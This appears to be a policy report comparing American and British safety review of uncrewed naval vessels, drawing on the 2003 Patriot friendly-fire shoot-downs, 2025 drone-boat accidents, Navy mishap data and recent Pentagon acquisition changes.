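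Taking people off a vessel can change which protections make sense. Bain suggests that designers might use a lighter structure, or fill a compartment with low-oxygen air to reduce the risk of fire. That air could kill a mechanic who went aboard for repairs, so the standards that protect life apply again whenever someone may be exposed to harm. The danger to other mariners remains whether or not anyone is aboard. For now, the Naval Authority assumes that any vessel that is a hazard to them must obey the collision regulations and have a competent coxswain supervising it.

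The Naval Authority's Software Integrity Policy sets safety requirements for the software itself. According to the regulator's guidance, software integrity requirements include considering how a cyber attack could affect the key hazard areas. For the patrol boat, engineers might ask whether an intruder could replace the detector's trained weights and cause a collision. A separate simulation service tests how navigation software behaves around other vessels. Neither Bain nor the guidance specifies how much code analysis or testing the policy requires, so it isn't clear how its requirements compare with the American levels of rigor.

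### British arguments and American tasks

In both countries, the people who want to use a system must supply the evidence. A US developer can supply much of it by completing the tasks for its software's criticality index. If it doesn't finish them, an official can still accept the recorded risk. A British project must persuade the Naval Authority before it gets a certificate. It must also show that the sacrifice needed to reduce risk further, including any lost military capability, would be disproportionate to the benefit. However, the ministry can grant waivers.

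British rules also cover more vessels than the US Navy's weapon safety board does. They require every platform, even an unarmed patrol boat, to go to a safety regulator for possible registration, though the regulator might not register a low-risk craft.

The British approach adapts more easily to new technology. An American developer can look up its tasks at the start, but some of them reveal little about a neural network. A British developer can propose evidence that suits the network, such as separate results for wooden boats at night. But the developer may not know whether the evidence is sufficient until the certifiers respond, as NavyX discovered.

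The British system is also better suited to widening a limited approval, because the approval already states where and how the vessel may operate. A project can revise its risk assessment, add evidence for the next activity, and ask the Naval Authority to extend the certificate. American programmes can also begin with limited tests and return to the board as the system changes, but repeating the same tasks wouldn't show that the boat was ready for busier waters.

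Before the Navy permits the patrol boat to operate in new conditions, it needs evidence that covers those conditions. A thousand hours on an empty range could show that the boat's engine, radio link and emergency stop were reliable, but wouldn't include any encounters with fishermen. Before opening the area to other traffic, the Navy could stage 60 independent crossings with small boats. If the patrol boat handled all of them safely, the Navy could claim with 95% confidence that the boat fails in fewer than about one in 20 such crossings. That might justify a supervised trial among a few fishing boats, but it wouldn't be nearly enough for unsupervised patrols with 20 encounters a night.

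## Do the reviews prevent accidents, and what do they cost?

Safety reviews probably prevent some accidents, but it's hard to say how many. The US Navy's weapon safety board doesn't publish most of its findings. A fair test would compare weapons that went through review with similar ones that didn't, but the Navy's rules let few weapons, if any, skip it. Accident investigations reveal more about what reviews can miss. The hearings take little time, but preparing for them can take up much of a short schedule.

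### Five years of mishap reports

In the 1990s, the office that ran the board also collected reports of explosives mishaps in the Navy and Marine Corps. Kratovil gave these figures:

| Fiscal year | Safety-related reports | Caused by personnel error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,192 | 492 | 41% |
| 1995 | 1,240 | 523 | 42% |
| 1996 | 1,286 | 558 | 43% |
| 1997 | 1,409 | 564 | 40% |
| 1998, to 1 July | 935 | 404 | 43% |

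Reports of weapons mishaps rose by 18% between 1994 and 1997. Units may have handled more ammunition or reported more small events, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that weapons became more dangerous. The vast majority of the mishaps were minor, such as a small explosive device going off during aircraft maintenance. If the board had prevented another fire as deadly as the Forrestal's, which also did $72 million of damage, the number of reports would hardly have changed.

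Personnel error caused about two in five of these mishaps. A design review has limited power to prevent such errors, although a better design can make some of them harder to commit. Kratovil's office watched the rate of personnel error for signs that units needed more training or more people.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, mistakenly shot down an American fighter and a British one. Three airmen died, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Another Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of about 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same rate, 18%, and calls it unacceptable.

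A summary by British investigators describes how a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, so the crew fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

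FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it appeared to the crew to be working. The Patriot operators were newly trained, had less than a minute to decide, and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the causes also included broad classification criteria and rules of engagement that weren't robust enough. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria covered missiles from all over the world. Criteria that broad will also match many things that aren't missiles.

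The patrol boat could have the same problem. Suppose its gun is allowed to fire at any small craft that heads straight for the boat at more than 15 knots, and one harmless craft in 1,000 does this, perhaps because its skipper hasn't noticed the patrol boat. If the patrol boat meets 5,000 harmless craft for every attacker, about five of every six craft that fit the description will be harmless.

It isn't clear whether an Army safety board had reviewed the Patriot's criteria. Even if one had, its findings might not have been enough, because people already knew about the weakness. The Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, called the problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it robustly. The Forrestal's officers had also known their bombs were in poor condition.

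SpaceNews reported that the advisers concluded the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. But the operators were badly prepared for that role. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained the responsible officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". A reviewer who counted the operator as an independent safeguard would have been relying on those skills.

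### Two drone-boat accidents in 2025

In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second uncrewed boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

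Several weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, so this explanation depends on one unnamed source. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

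It isn't publicly known whether safety reviewers had examined these boats. If the boats were unarmed, the weapon safety board probably hadn't. An ordinary functional hazard analysis should catch the towing hazard, because engineers doing one ask what would happen if the engine ran at the wrong time. They could then give the boat a towing mode in which it ignores commands to accelerate.

A fault in how one company's boat connects to another company's software is easier to miss than a fault within either product, because each company can analyse its own product thoroughly and assume that the other has checked the connection.

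| Where the fault lay | Tornado shoot-down | Drone-boat accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The investigators' main concern was the criteria, not a coding error | Software failures, with few public details |
| Procedures | Rules of engagement didn't protect friendly aircraft well enough | Human error, but it isn't clear whether the procedures were wrong or someone broke them |
| Training | The Army had concentrated on ballistic missiles | Unknown |
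| Integration | The Tornado's identification equipment failed, and the Army couldn't combine data from the Patriot's radar and other sensors | Onboard systems and external software failed to communicate |

Code analysis alone probably wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because a program can correctly apply criteria that are too broad. Reviewers would also have had to question the criteria, and someone with authority over the Patriot would have had to act on their findings.

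### What the board's staff found lacking

*Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D* (Caro, 2005) described problems that staff supporting the weapon safety board had seen in weapon programmes. The edition of the standard then in force set out what companies had to achieve but no longer listed the tasks for achieving it. In a request for bids, the Navy might say only that the bidder "shall execute a system safety program". Bidders then proposed whatever safety work made their bids most competitive, and the Navy and the winning company could disagree later about what the contract required.

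Caro wanted the Navy to name the required analyses and tests in its requests for bids and to involve safety staff in choosing the winner. She also warned safety engineers against spending all their time on problems raised in design meetings, because someone had to check that the programme had covered every type of hazard analysis. A company that no longer had to deliver a particular document still had to do the work behind it.

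The standard encouraged programmes to adapt its risk matrix to their own systems, but most simply used the example. Caro also thought they needed a plan for the cumulative risk from many hazards. Suppose the patrol boat has 20 separate hazards that could each cause a fatal collision, and the chance from each is one in two million over the boat's life:

| | Chance of a fatal collision | Probability rating | Risk level | Who accepts it |
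|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hazard alone | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| All 20 together | About 1 in 100,000 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |

The programme manager could accept the risk of each of the 20 hazards separately, and the more senior official might never see the total risk. A reviewer should therefore ask for the risk of each mishap as well as of each hazard.

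The 2012 edition of the standard addresses part of Caro's criticism by listing detailed tasks that a contract can require. A programme that leaves these tasks out of its contract may still get a vague safety plan.

### Prototypes without a certification plan

In 2022, Congress's auditors at GAO found a similar lack of planning for the Navy's prototypes of large uncrewed vessels. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (Moldafsky and Fish, 2022) reports that the plan for the medium surface vessel listed certifications it would need, including one for safety, but didn't explain how the Navy would use the prototypes to develop them. Naval engineers told the auditors that they had to convert certifications previously completed by a crew into ones that software could carry out, and officials expected this to take several years.

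The Navy agreed to revise its plans. In September 2024 it said it was still revising them, and GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) lists the recommendation as open. GAO also found that the Navy's criteria for moving a prototype into a regular purchasing programme were vague and subjective.

Poor planning for certification can slow fielding. If engineers discover after building a vessel that it doesn't meet a safety requirement, they may have to rebuild part of it. Moldafsky and Fish also describe an earlier attempt to use automation to reduce the number of sailors needed. The Navy cut the crews of some ships, but the automated systems didn't work as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy eventually increased the crews again.

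### How much time does a review take?

The board held roughly 55 formal reviews a year in the late 1990s, which at two hours each came to about 110 hours. A programme that went through all four recommended reviews would have spent eight hours in front of the board. According to Kratovil, the headquarters division that ran the board had 16 staff in 1998, who also handled explosives inspections, training and policy. The board also drew on many specialists from elsewhere.

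Preparation takes longer, because a joint review requires the safety data package 45 days ahead. Even if all other work stopped during each wait, four such waits would delay a programme by only 180 days. That is about 4% of the almost 12 years that major weapon programmes take on average to deliver an initial capability, according to a GAO estimate cited in *Prototype Warfare* (Richards, 2026). But in a six-month programme, a single 45-day wait would take up a quarter of the schedule.

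These figures leave out the engineers' analysis and any redesign that follows, which are probably the largest costs. Some of that work would be necessary even without a board, because the programme would still have to find and fix its hazards.

### The case for going to sea sooner

The Navy now wants some uncrewed vessels on schedules that short. In March 2026 it requested medium-sized vessels and planned one on-water test by the end of September, followed by production or leasing without a year of prototyping in between, according to Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026). The Navy expected the first production vessel in the 2027 fiscal year.

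Even this plan has fallen behind schedule. In late November, Richards wrote that seven companies were still testing vessels at sea and should finish in December. Each company that succeeds will receive $15 million and can compete for production. Shephard Media's *Production-ready beats prototype-ready in the US Navy’s MUSV marketplace* reports that HII and Saronic have received production orders for ten vessels each, and that a third company has received a contract.

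Richards supports putting prototypes into the fleet early, because sailors find uses and problems that engineers don't anticipate. Testers normally check whether a vessel meets a requirement, and he wants the Navy also to consider whether experience at sea should change the requirement. In 2023, four uncrewed prototypes travelled 46,651 nautical miles across the Pacific in five months, mostly under autonomous control, and worked alongside an aircraft carrier group.

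His main historical example is USS Langley, an experimental aircraft carrier of the 1920s. Its captain tried new ways of loading the deck and a faster pace of flying, and the lessons became foundations of American carrier operations. In Britain, RUSI's *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain* similarly recommends fielding early prototypes in realistic tests so that operators can help improve them.

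This is a strong argument against writing every requirement years in advance. GAO, which criticised the Navy for its lack of certification plans, also favours building, testing and revising uncrewed systems in short cycles. Certification planning is compatible with short cycles, because the Navy can send a prototype to sea early and use the trials to answer a list of safety questions.

Richards mainly blames fixed requirements and rigid, sequential development for the delays, so the argument is weaker against safety review. The drone-boat accidents can support either side. Both happened in tests, before the boats were used in war, and the Navy presumably learned something from them. But the captain of the support boat could have drowned, and asking a basic question about towing might have prevented that accident without any trial.

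### Who bears the risk of a short schedule?

A fault that engineers don't find in a desk review or on a test range may show up in service. Suppose the Navy buys ten patrol boats after a short trial, and a fault in their shared software makes them fail to detect one fishing boat in 1,000. If each patrol boat encounters 20 fishing boats a night, the ten would have 200 encounters a night and fail to detect a fishing boat about every five nights. The Navy would gather experience much faster than with one prototype, but fishermen who never agreed to take part would be exposed to the fault, and engineers would then have to correct it on ten boats.

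Operators are also at risk. Richards notes that the Langley's captain changed its procedures over the objections of aviators who thought the new methods were dangerous. Those aviators at least knew about the experiment and could object, whereas the crew of the Tornado had no say in the Patriot's criteria and apparently didn't know that their own identification equipment had failed.

Delay can also lead to deaths if sailors go without a weapon that would have protected them. The official who sets the schedule usually isn't exposed to the danger from waiting or from moving too soon. Early trials are easier to justify when the Navy first clears the area and analyses the obvious hazards. It should also decide in advance which results would delay production.

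### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent policy changes aim to speed up purchasing and don't directly alter the safety boards. In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to fewer than 50 people. That office oversees realistic testing and doesn't run the WSESRB, but safety reviewers use test results. With fewer independent testers, they may have to rely more on the programme's own account of its tests.

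In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the defence secretary gave officials power to waive requirements not set by statute. It isn't clear whether this power covers weapon safety reviews, but in principle it might, because the WSESRB's authority comes from Navy instructions and MIL-STD-882E is a departmental standard. The 720-hour engine test is harder to waive because Congress put it into law.

According to GAO, the 2026 defence act defined a new senior official, the portfolio acquisition executive, with authority over the plans, budgets and execution of a group of programmes. Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reported that the Navy's executive for autonomous systems is meant to bring together 47 separate programmes. If the executive also takes over the program executive officer's role in accepting serious risks, the person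 under pressure to deliver all these systems quickly will decide whether those risks are acceptable. But a single office could also notice a fault shared by several vessels, which separate programmes might miss.

The September 2026 memo that limits repeat reviews of counter-drone weapons affects safety review most directly. A material change would still allow a new review, so the memo's effect depends largely on what counts as one. In Iraq, the Patriot's broad criteria contributed to the deaths of two airmen, though the same settings might have caused little trouble where no friendly aircraft were flying. A reviewer who looked only for changes in a weapon's design or software could miss that kind of risk, so when a weapon moves to a new area, someone should at least ask who else will be there.
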